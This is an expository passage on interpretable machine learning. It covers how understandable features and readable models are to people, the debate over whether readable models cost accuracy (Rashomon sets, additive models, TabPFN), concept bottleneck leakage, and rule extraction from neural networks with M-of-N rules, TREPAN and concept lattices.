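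### Short rules about meaningless columns

If we rename the columns of the drinks table "component 1" to "component 5", the lattice keeps its eleven concepts and every implication remains true. A reader can still see that coffee has component 4 and herb tea does not, but this doesn't explain why coffee gets a yes. A lattice over the pixels of an image has the same problem, and so does one over the dimensions of an embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word or a picture.

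Most of the card payment features that Lumadjeng and colleagues used mean nothing to a reader, because the publishers of the data had replaced the original columns with anonymous mixtures of them to protect customers. A formula with about three of the features detected fraud almost as well as one with all thirty. The shorter formula is very readable if we only count features, but a cardholder could learn nothing from it about why the bank blocked a payment.

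*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for comparing how understandable features are, validated with 1,440 participants. People rate how far they agree with eight or nine statements about a feature. Some statements are about what the feature means and how it was measured, and others are about whether it makes sense as a basis for the prediction. The feature's score for a group of people is the average of their ratings. This score measures how well people think they understand the feature, so a feature that everyone confidently misunderstands would score well.

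In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate how understandable the features of two datasets were, one about customers who leave a phone company and one about recognising smokers from medical measurements. Surprisingly, the lowest-rated medical feature was "hearing (left)", below the abbreviations for liver enzymes. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that the unit of measurement confused people. This is plausible, since a familiar word doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know whether a high number is good.

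The pilot also showed how turning categories into yes-or-no features can spoil an explanation. The phone company offers monthly, one-year and two-year contracts, and each type became a separate column. One generated explanation gave a customer's two-year contract as a reason to predict that they would stay, but listed not having a monthly contract as a reason against that prediction. To the customer these are the same fact, so the explanation seems contradictory.

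In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (October 2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues reported a test of whether readers benefit from more understandable features. They trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. To recognise smokers, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and a kidney value. The two models' balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

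In all, 126 people judged explanations of the two models' predictions. Some saw both explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with the more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone company and 200 of 300 for the smokers. Others rated each explanation separately on a scale from 10 to 50 and gave both kinds almost the same ratings, with average differences of 1.03 and 0.08 points. So people noticed an improvement when they compared the explanations directly, but it was too small to show up in separate ratings. Neither task tested whether people understood the explanations correctly.

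### What readers can do with a readable model

Tests of what people can do are less encouraging than their ratings. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

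In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two features and their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights, even though following the model would have improved their estimates. The participants also saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this weight corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

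This probably happened because the weights took up participants' attention. In another experiment, a note pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. Participants who saw the weights also did better if they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. The group that saw eight features with their weights was the worst at predicting the model's output, although the display contained everything they needed to calculate it.

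A model's readability depends on its form as well as its size. In a 2011 study by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, people solved problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with trees or rules. Preferences may depend on the reader's profession. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed four versions of their loan and fraud models to 36 people. Those with a background in finance or risk chose a sentence such as "predict default when total interest received is high" in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose a points system or a simple count in 72%. The participants had not been told that the points system for loans was a much worse classifier.

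Nearly all of these participants could say how a given condition affected the prediction, but that is an easy question. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared two harder abilities, predicting a model's answers and stating its rule in words. Among people who had seen fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule, while 9 stated a wrong one and 2 had noticed no pattern. In another group, whose explanations were correct 85% of the time, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but 9 of those 17 predicted less than 80% of the answers correctly. The task used unfamiliar curves over time, which are hard to describe in a few sentences, so the gap between predicting answers and stating the rule may be smaller for a table of drinks or loans.

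The most direct comparison of rules and weights is *Rules or Weights?* by Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026). They trained neural networks to judge wine quality and to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, then explained each network with either a small decision tree or a weighted sum. The 340 participants predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the answer by changing a single feature.

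People correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom answers and 74.8% of the wine answers when they could see the tree, but only 63.9% of each from memory. Guessing would give 50%. Weights were easier to remember, and hiding them made no significant difference. However, people who could see the weights correctly predicted only 65.6% of the mushroom answers, perhaps because a weighted sum describes poorly how the mushroom features combine.

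The trees were only two or three questions deep and agreed with the network in 90% of the cases. A person who read them without mistakes would therefore have scored 90%, but participants scored more than ten points lower, even though they had passed a screening test that another 300 people failed. Reversing an answer was even harder. For the wines, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. Participants were not responsible for all of these failures, because a change that crosses a threshold in the tree does not always change the network's answer.

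Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two depths, but this is weak evidence about a tree with twenty levels. Their results suggest that a clerk should have even a short rule on paper when applying it.

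## How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

A bank that replaces a neural network with a rule short enough for a clerk to follow may make more mistakes. If accuracy falls by two percentage points, 20 more loan applicants in every thousand get the wrong answer. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued since 2001 about whether to expect such a loss.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, thought that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, in which 50 or 100 trees vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He compared the two on ten datasets, including these five:

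| Dataset | Errors of a single tree | Errors of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman's advice was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and readability. She writes that on well-prepared tables with meaningful columns, deep networks and forests are often not significantly better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. One of her examples is a three-rule list that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as a commercial score. She also criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The diagram is not based on data, and its axes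 have no units. Fuseini and Alhassan Mumuni drew a similar diagram in their 2025 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, but add that simple models are competitive on simpler problems.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the conflict Breiman saw to the simple models he used. These were weighted sums and trees from CART, a 1984 program that chooses one split at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. His table therefore reflects the weakness of CART as well as any weakness of trees in general. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, objected at the time that his own readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this result typical, though Breiman thought it was an exception.

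Rudin also distinguishes noisy problems from problems without noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, but one borrower may repay a loan while another with an identical record does not. No model can predict that difference from their records, so a complicated model has less to gain on noisy problems. Breiman's figures fit this fairly well. The forest hardly improves on the tree for diabetes, where both make many mistakes, but it cuts the errors on letters and digits by more than 60%. The glass data fit less well, since the forest helps a lot there and still gets 22% wrong.

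### When many models are equally good

Both sides start from the observation that very different models can have nearly the same error. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of thirty, and many of the resulting formulas may have close to the lowest error. When Breiman removed 2–3% of the rows from a dataset, he could get a very different tree with almost the same error on test data. He concluded that one shouldn't trust any single model to show which features matter. Rudin concludes, more hopefully, that with so many good models, some are probably readable.

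Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* of a class of models F as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

Here L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error one will accept. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model class that is in the set.

In the drinks example, there are 32 classifiers that answer yes if a drink has at least one feature from a chosen list. Only the list "alcoholic, caffeinic" gets all seven drinks right. If we accept one mistake, the set contains three classifiers, and if we accept two, it contains 17 of the 32. The larger set includes a simpler rule, "alcoholic", which is wrong about coffee and cola, and several classifiers that answer yes to every drink. A large set is useful only if θ is small enough that the extra mistakes are acceptable.

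A large enough Rashomon set contains whole neighbourhoods of similar functions. If simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, each neighbourhood contains a simple function, which is accurate because every function in the set is. For example, the neighbourhood of a wavy curve includes smoother curves that nearly match it.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set of models that perform about equally well is often large for tables about lending, health or crime. According to Rudin's summary, noise makes complicated models do worse on test data, so the analyst switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. Measuring the set directly is difficult, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb. If very different algorithms, such as boosted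 trees, neural networks and logistic regression, get similar results, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a readable model.

The argument works only if the simple class of models can approximate the complicated one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states that this condition generally holds, and that a single tree of depth about five often matches boosted trees on tabular data. But the rule "at least 10 of 19 features" from an earlier section is a counterexample. If all inputs are equally likely, no tree of depth five can agree with this rule on more than 68% of them. A points system matches the rule perfectly and is readable, but an analyst who tried only small trees would wrongly conclude that a readable model must be much less accurate.

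The argument also doesn't provide the simple model. Finding the best small tree or scorecard can be NP-hard, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge.

### Comparing readable models with each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested readable models on 216 real datasets, 79 for classification into two classes and 137 for regression (predicting a number). It compared nine regression methods and seven classification methods, with four methods appearing in both groups. For each dataset and method, it used half of the rows for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing, and repeated this four times. Ordinary decision trees could have at most six levels.

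The most accurate method overall was the *explainable boosting machine*, a kind of generalized additive model. Such a model computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that converts one feature into points. In a plain weighted sum, every curve is a straight line, so each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin points out that this is unrealistic for re-arrest, where the risk falls with age and then levels off. A curve can follow that shape, and a reader can see it on a graph.

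An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from many very small trees. Each tree looks at one feature and corrects a little of the error left by the earlier trees. The program cycles through all the features many times, then adds together the trees for each feature, such as age, to get a single step-shaped curve for that feature. Training is complicated, but anyone can look up the points on each finished curve and add them up.

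Separate curves can't express every rule. The curve for a yes-or-no feature has only two points, so a model using only such features is a weighted sum and can't represent "exactly one of alcoholic and sparkling". An explainable boosting machine can represent this rule by adding a term for the pair of features, for instance by giving one point for each feature and subtracting two if the drink has both. The benchmark allowed up to two such pairs. Each pair needs a two-way table or a heat map instead of a curve, so a model with dozens of pairs would be much harder to read.

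Another additive model in the benchmark, IGANN, learns its curves with small neural networks. It starts with straight lines and bends them only where needed to fit the data. *Symbolic regression*, which the benchmark used only to predict numbers, searches for a short formula made from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms.

For classification, the benchmark also included GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree as a whole, as CART does not. Programs of this kind minimise

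share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of endpoints

so λ is the price of an endpoint. For the drinks, the correct tree has three endpoints and makes no mistakes, which costs 3λ. A tree with a single endpoint that always answers yes misclassifies two of the seven drinks, which costs 2/7 + λ. The correct tree is cheaper if λ is below 1/7, or about 0.14. At a higher price, the program would return the useless tree, and it would be right to do so by its own formula.

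In regression, the ranking was clear. Explainable boosting machines came first, followed by a group containing symbolic regression, IGANN and a formula with squares and products of the features. Ordinary linear regression was near the bottom.

In classification, explainable boosting machines had only a slight advantage. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of each other within each class, did badly on most datasets. The results of the other five methods overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Properties of a dataset, such as its size or how far its classes overlap, rarely predicted which method would do better. So someone who needs a readable classifier should try several kinds.

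GOSDT's trees were about as accurate as ordinary ones and had far fewer nodes, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. If an ordinary tree takes a second to train, GOSDT's would take less than two minutes. That delay hardly matters when a lender will use the tree for a year to decide on loans.

The benchmark included no opaque algorithms, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. The overlap between such different methods might suggest large Rashomon sets, but the rule of thumb calls for testing opaque algorithms too. The benchmark also defines readable methods generously enough to include nearest neighbours, which predicts the majority class of the most similar stored cases and whose stored form is the entire training table.

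### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

For many years, *boosted trees* were the usual choice for accurate predictions from tables. Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost train trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and let every tree use many features at once. The resulting model can contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read as a whole.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared opaque and readable models on two datasets. The models used six numeric features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 in one, and predicted whether a customer will leave a bank in the other.

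| Model | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on bank customers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| Random forest | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Neural network | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Logistic regression | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Decision tree | 80.4% | 83.6% |

The best readable model was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best opaque one on the income data and 2.1 points less accurate on the bank customer data. The best readable model was different for each dataset, so a bank that had considered only logistic regression would have overestimated the loss of accuracy at almost five points. The true loss could be smaller, because the comparison included no additive model, or larger, because the trees could have up to 20 levels and may have been too large to read.

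Recently, *pretrained tabular networks* have overtaken boosted trees in many tests. The best known, TabPFN, is trained once on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A user then gives it a table of labelled rows and a new row, and it predicts the new row's label without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for such networks, puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, the model's strongest version ranks first on the 38 classification datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark.

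These results raise the standard for readable models. One that matches XGBoost would have been impressive in 2018 but may now fall two or three points short. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on 14 datasets about loan defaults, a typical noisy problem, and TabPFN-3 had the better average score on 13. This result is better evidence of how regularly TabPFN-3 wins than of how much a bank would gain from using it. Even so, it makes a 2025 claim by Rudin look too strong. She wrote that very complex neural networks had made no impression on many noisy problems and could not do so, because of the Rashomon effect.

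Models in the Rashomon set are nearly equal on the training data, but some will do better than others on new data, and the training data alone can't show which. A pretrained network has learned common patterns from many other tables, which probably helps it choose, especially when there are few rows. The Rashomon argument may still be correct that some simple model predicts almost as well, but an analyst with only one small table may have no way to recognise it.

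The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model also varies between datasets, which an average doesn't show. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a breast cancer dataset, logistic regression scored 0.852, ahead of both XGBoost (0.773) and CatBoost (0.830) but behind a version of TabPFN (0.885). On data about customer behaviour, it again beat both kinds of boosted trees, but it scored 0.855 against TabPFN's 0.994. On a third dataset, logistic regression beat TabPFN with a perfect score. Finding the difference for a particular table therefore requires training good models of both kinds on it.

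Additive models may reduce the loss of accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a 2025 comparison by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on these models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy. For tables with meaningful columns, a reasonable guess is that a readable model loses zero to a few percentage points of accuracy, and occasionally much more.

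### Images and text

A photograph of a drink consists of millions of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. It has no column for "caffeinic", so a classifier has to learn useful features from the pixels. Rudin agrees that deep networks have a large advantage on such data. Breiman's earlier results for digits also suggested this advantage. A single tree working on 256 pixels got 17.1% wrong, and a neural network designed for the task got 5.1% wrong.

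Learning the features is often harder than making the final decision from them. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) trained different classifiers on embeddings of pictures or text. With the longest embeddings, logistic regression reached an average accuracy of 87.2% and TabPFN 85.8%. With the shortest, TabPFN led by 81.0% to 80.0%. So a plain weighted sum like logistic regression can do very well, but a reader gains little from seeing the weight on a single number in an embedding.

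A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to make these features readable. One network scores the image on each of a list of named concepts, such as "hot" or "sparkling". A second, usually simple, model then predicts the class from these scores alone. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the class. The user can see which concepts led to a decision and correct their scores. If the first network mistakes a reflection on a glass for bubbles, the user can set "sparkling" to zero and run the second model again.

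The bottleneck can reduce accuracy because anything the concepts leave out is lost. As Mumuni and Mumuni note, the constraints that make such models explainable can harm prediction. Suppose the only concepts are "hot" and "sparkling", and the class is still "contains alcohol or caffeine". Herb tea and coffee are then identical, so the second model must get one of them wrong. Mineral water is identical to beer, cola and champagne, so the model must also get at least one of those four wrong. It can therefore classify at most five of the seven drinks correctly. Mistakes in recognising the concepts reduce accuracy further. If a decision needs two concepts, and the network gets each right 95% of the time independently, both are right only about 90% of the time.

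A model can avoid this loss in a way that makes its explanations misleading. Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and if both parts train together to predict the class, the first network can encode extra information in the decimals. It might give "hot" a score of 0.90 for herb tea and 0.99 for coffee. The second model can then output yes for a hot drink only if the score is above 0.95. It can separate mineral water from the other sparkling drinks in the same way and get all seven right. But the explanation for coffee would be that it is *very* hot, when the network had in fact detected coffee. This is called *leakage*, because the score carries information that the concept's name doesn't mention.

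Rounding every score to 0 or 1 tests for this kind of leakage. In the example, it would reduce the number of correctly classified drinks from seven to five. A concept bottleneck model that is as accurate as an ordinary network is therefore not necessarily a success. Its success also depends on how accurate it remains when its scores encode only whether each named concept is present. Adding "caffeinic" and "alcoholic" to the list of concepts would solve the problem properly, provided that the network can recognise them in a photograph.

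A feature's name can also fail to match its content in tabular data. Besides the models in the table above, Elhadri and colleagues tested their own network, XNNTab, which was 82.3% accurate on the income data and 86.1% accurate on the bank customer data. It computes a weighted sum of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network. A separate program names each feature by finding a rule that describes the people whose data activate it strongly. Elhadri and colleagues say that XNNTab is fully interpretable and loses very little accuracy.

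The names, however, are only approximate. The rule for one income feature, "age at most 26 and education level at most 12", covers 73% of the people who activate that feature strongly. Elhadri and colleagues explain one prediction for a 48-year-old who works 60 hours a week. One of the active features, which counts towards a low income, is named "age at most 24 and at most 31 hours a week", and the names of two others describe people aged 22 or younger. The arithmetic is correct and every number is visible, but anyone who believed the names would be misled. XNNTab's accuracy therefore comes from its learned features, and a model that used the rules instead might be less accurate.

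### Labour and undecided cases

Besides any loss of accuracy, readable models take extra work, because someone has to define features that mean something. Labelling 10,000 photographs with 50 concepts each requires half a million judgements. The drinks table needed a new column for "caffeine-free" and a new row for Irish coffee before the lattice produced good rules. Rudin accepts that readable models can require a lot of expertise and computing time, and that many organisations have nobody with the right training. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

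Building a readable model can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some more than a century old. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could understand the simple models and point out what looked wrong, and correcting the data improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did. A benchmark can't measure this benefit, because every method receives the same finished table. It also leaves out the hours people spent making the columns meaningful. The corrected data would presumably help an opaque model too, so some of the gain comes from the process of building a readable model rather than from the model itself.

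A readable model can also leave some cases undecided. The original lattice classifier was right about all five drinks it classified but left herb tea and mineral water undecided. Its accuracy is 100% if undecided cases are excluded, or 71% if they count as mistakes. Neither figure is enough without the number of undecided cases. If a lender's rules leave 100 of every 1,000 applicants undecided and a loan officer needs 15 minutes for each, those 100 applicants take 25 hours of work. The lender can avoid this work by giving them all the same default answer, but then it has to count the resulting mistakes.

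Opaque models can leave cases undecided too, by giving no answer when a score is close to the threshold. If perceptron C answered only when its score was at least one point from zero, it would no longer misclassify still water, but wine would be the only one of the seven drinks it classified. A fair comparison would let both kinds of model pass the same number of cases to a person and then count the mistakes among the rest.

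## Can a trained network be translated into a readable structure?

A lender that already has an accurate neural network may not want to start again with a readable model. It could instead try to translate the network into rules or a tree, which is called *rule extraction*. The translation should be short and accurate, with high *fidelity*, meaning that it usually agrees with the network. Improving one of these qualities often makes another worse.

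Perceptron C wrongly outputs yes for still water. The rule "alcoholic or caffeinic" is a short translation of C that agrees with it on all seven drinks in the table, but on only 13 of the 16 possible drinks (81%). The rule is right and C is wrong about the other three, including still water, so a more faithful translation of C would be less accurate.

### One sum, many rules

C also has an exact translation. It outputs yes if a drink meets at least two of these four conditions: alcoholic, caffeinated, not hot, not sparkling. A rule of this form is called an *M-of-N rule*. Expressing it as if-then rules would take six, one for each pair of conditions. One of the six is "if a drink is not hot and not sparkling, then yes", which makes the mistake about still water obvious.

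The number of if-then rules grows quickly. Suppose a unit adds up ten yes-or-no features with equal weights and outputs yes if at least five are present. There are 252 ways to choose five features from ten, and each needs its own rule, because an input with exactly those five features fits none of the other rules. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 5 of these 10", can replace all 252.

Shorter sets of ordinary rules match the unit much less closely. For example, "at least two of the first three features" takes only three if-then rules, but if all inputs are equally likely, it agrees with the unit on only 69% of them, compared with 62% for always answering yes.

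An M-of-N rule is exact only when the features are interchangeable. Training rarely gives features equal weights, so extracting such rules from a real network requires rounding them somewhat.

### Rules from a network that started as rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested this approach on promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. They used published biological rules specifying which of the four DNA letters should appear at which position. The rules were too strict and recognised none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences.

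Towell and Shavlik therefore converted the rules into a neural network. Most units stood for a condition or conclusion in the rules, and weak extra connections allowed training to add whatever the rules had missed. With 57 positions and four possible letters at each, the network had 228 inputs, and it had about 3,000 connections. After training, they turned it back into rules in six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming connections by similar weight.
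2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove any group that can't affect whether the unit switches on, or that no training example needs for its correct classification.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have shifted when a unit switches on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Replace the weights with counts where this takes no more than five rules.

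One of their examples is a unit with three connections of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. Two large weights add up to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, while one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never matter, and the unit can be rewritten as the rule "at least 2 of the 3 inputs with large weights".

The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off and keeps its meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually kept their meanings, so they could label the extracted rules with the biologists' terms. A network trained from scratch does not start with such terms.

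For comparison, Towell and Shavlik also listed ordinary if-then rules for each unit, up to a limit. This produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, which agreed with the network on 87% of the training sequences. The M-of-N rules agreed on 99%, and the printed example has only nine of them. Five are still weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky". But a biologist could learn from them that the network had stopped using the original rules about how the DNA twists.

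The second test was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. The M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training sequences and were more accurate than the network on new sequences. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removed weak connections that had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

On the promoter sequences that the network misclassified, the rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time, far below their overall fidelity. Since there are only two classes, the rules were right on the other 90%. This helps with finding promoters but not with understanding why the network makes mistakes, because the rules don't reproduce most of them.

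Towell and Shavlik also used artificial problems with a known answer. In one, an imaginary figure belongs to a class if it meets exactly two of six conditions, such as smiling or holding a sword. This can be written as fifteen ordinary rules with six conditions each, or as one rule that combines two M-of-N conditions (at least two, but not at least three). They started networks from slightly wrong versions of the rule. Some networks never learned even the training examples, but whenever the M-of-N method learned the problem, it recovered exactly the correct rule.

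### A tree grown from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a program that trains a decision tree to predict the labels a neural network assigns. TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights or require a network built from rules.

An ordinary tree program has less data to work with as the tree gets deeper. If a table has 300 rows and every test splits the remaining rows in half, each branch has only nine or ten rows after five tests. TREPAN can generate as many inputs as it needs and run the network on them. Given perceptron C, it could generate an input for still water and find that C's output is yes.

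TREPAN grows the tree where this is likely to raise fidelity most. For each endpoint, it calculates

(share of inputs that reach the endpoint) × (1 − fidelity at the endpoint)

and expands the one with the highest value. An endpoint that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, has a value of 0.04. It comes before one that only 5% of inputs reach, with 50% disagreement, which has a value of 0.025.

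At the chosen endpoint, TREPAN first finds the best test of a single feature, then tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, so that "caffeinic" might become "at least one of alcoholic and caffeinic". It uses at least 1,000 inputs, real or invented, to choose each test. It stops splitting a branch once the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same class, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

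The invented inputs may be unrealistic, because TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how common it is in the table. With the drinks table, about half of the invented drinks would be both alcoholic and nonalcoholic, or neither. The tree might then use some of its tests to match the network's behaviour on drinks that can't exist.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data:

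| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a larger set) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

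The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also contained fewer tests. Counting tests somewhat understates the size of TREPAN's trees, because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's ten tests contained 36 conditions, still far fewer than the ordinary tree's 155.

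The promoter trees were almost as accurate as the networks but disagreed with them on about one sequence in seven. The figures imply that only the tree was right on about 6% of the sequences, and only the network on about 9%. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a tree describes a network well.

TREPAN has had several successors and applications. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports a tree that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network it came from. According to *Single Tree Approximation*, a later version added four ways of choosing tests to keep the tree compact. Another method replaced a group of networks with one tree through genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate trees. The small trees that Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed to their participants served the same purpose.

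TREPAN needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any kind of classifier. For the same reason, its trees may match the network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. The rule about nonalcoholic drinks had this limitation for perceptron A.

### The last layer as a table

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, examine only the final step of a network. They turn the last hidden layer into a table of the kind used in formal concept analysis. They start with two tables of numbers, each with one column per neuron in that layer. In the *object view*, each row is an input, such as a picture, and the entries are the neurons' values for that input. In the *class view*, each row is a class, and the entries are the weights that connect the neurons to that class's output.

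To score a class, the network multiplies the input's row by the class's row, entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a bias. Because the two rows have the same length, we can also treat them as points in the same space and assign each picture to the nearest class. Hirth and Hanika did this for 24 networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. On 100,000 test pictures, the nearest class matched the network's classification at least 93.5% of the time for 22 of the networks. The highest rate was 99.9%, and the lowest was 57.5%, for a compact network called MobileNetV1.

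The two tables therefore preserve most of what these networks do in their last step, but they aren't readable, because the networks have between 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer and the tables' entries are decimals.

To get crosses instead of decimals, Hirth and Hanika choose a threshold and give each neuron two columns, "above the threshold" and "not above it", much like "alcoholic" and "nonalcoholic". The earlier network for "exactly one of alcoholic and sparkling" can serve as an example. Its unit 1 is ReLU(alcoholic − sparkling) and its unit 2 is ReLU(sparkling − alcoholic). With a threshold of zero, the object view becomes:

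| Drinks | unit 1 above 0 | unit 1 not above 0 | unit 2 above 0 | unit 2 not above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | x | | | x |
| Mineral water, cola | | x | x | |
| Herb tea, coffee, beer, champagne | | x | | x |

This table has a concept lattice with seven concepts, which gives rules such as "whenever unit 1 is above zero, unit 2 is not." The lattice puts coffee and champagne in the same concept, although they share none of the original features. The concepts show which drinks the network treats alike by its last layer, even if a person would group them differently.

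Replacing the decimals with crosses can greatly reduce fidelity. Sixteen of the ImageNet networks use ReLU in the last hidden layer, and for 12 of these the nearest class in the binary table matched the network's answer less than 4% of the time. The other eight networks use Swish, a smoother function that can produce negative values, and their answers matched 76% to 96% of the time. Hirth and Hanika explain that ReLU never produces a negative value, which makes it hard to find a threshold below which a neuron's value is meaningful. Every class still had its own pattern of crosses, so the classes remained distinguishable in principle.

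They got better results by training networks with this step in mind. They used Fruits-360, a collection of pictures of 131 types of fruit and vegetables. The best activation function was *tanh*, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. A threshold of zero divides its values almost evenly. In networks with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer, the binary table matched 94.3% of the network's answers with tanh and 79.9% with ReLU. These small tanh networks were less accurate than the ReLU networks, at 90.5% against 93.7%, but the difference almost disappeared with 32 neurons or more.

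Hirth and Hanika then tested five tanh networks on the same fruit pictures, including four well-known image networks with a layer of 16 neurons added at the end. Decision trees built on the binary columns agreed with these networks on 87.9% to 98.8% of the pictures. Such a tree needs at least 131 endpoints to output every type of fruit. The lattices were much larger, with 126,000 to 134,000 concepts each for 16 neurons and more than three million for 32. Leaving out the "not above" columns reduced the 16-neuron lattices to between 5,200 and 6,600 concepts, which is still far too many to read.

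However, a person can inspect a small part of such a lattice. In one network, a type of cherry and the plum had the same crosses, and in another, two kinds of apple did. The binary table therefore can't distinguish the fruits in each pair, though the network itself may still separate them by its decimal values.

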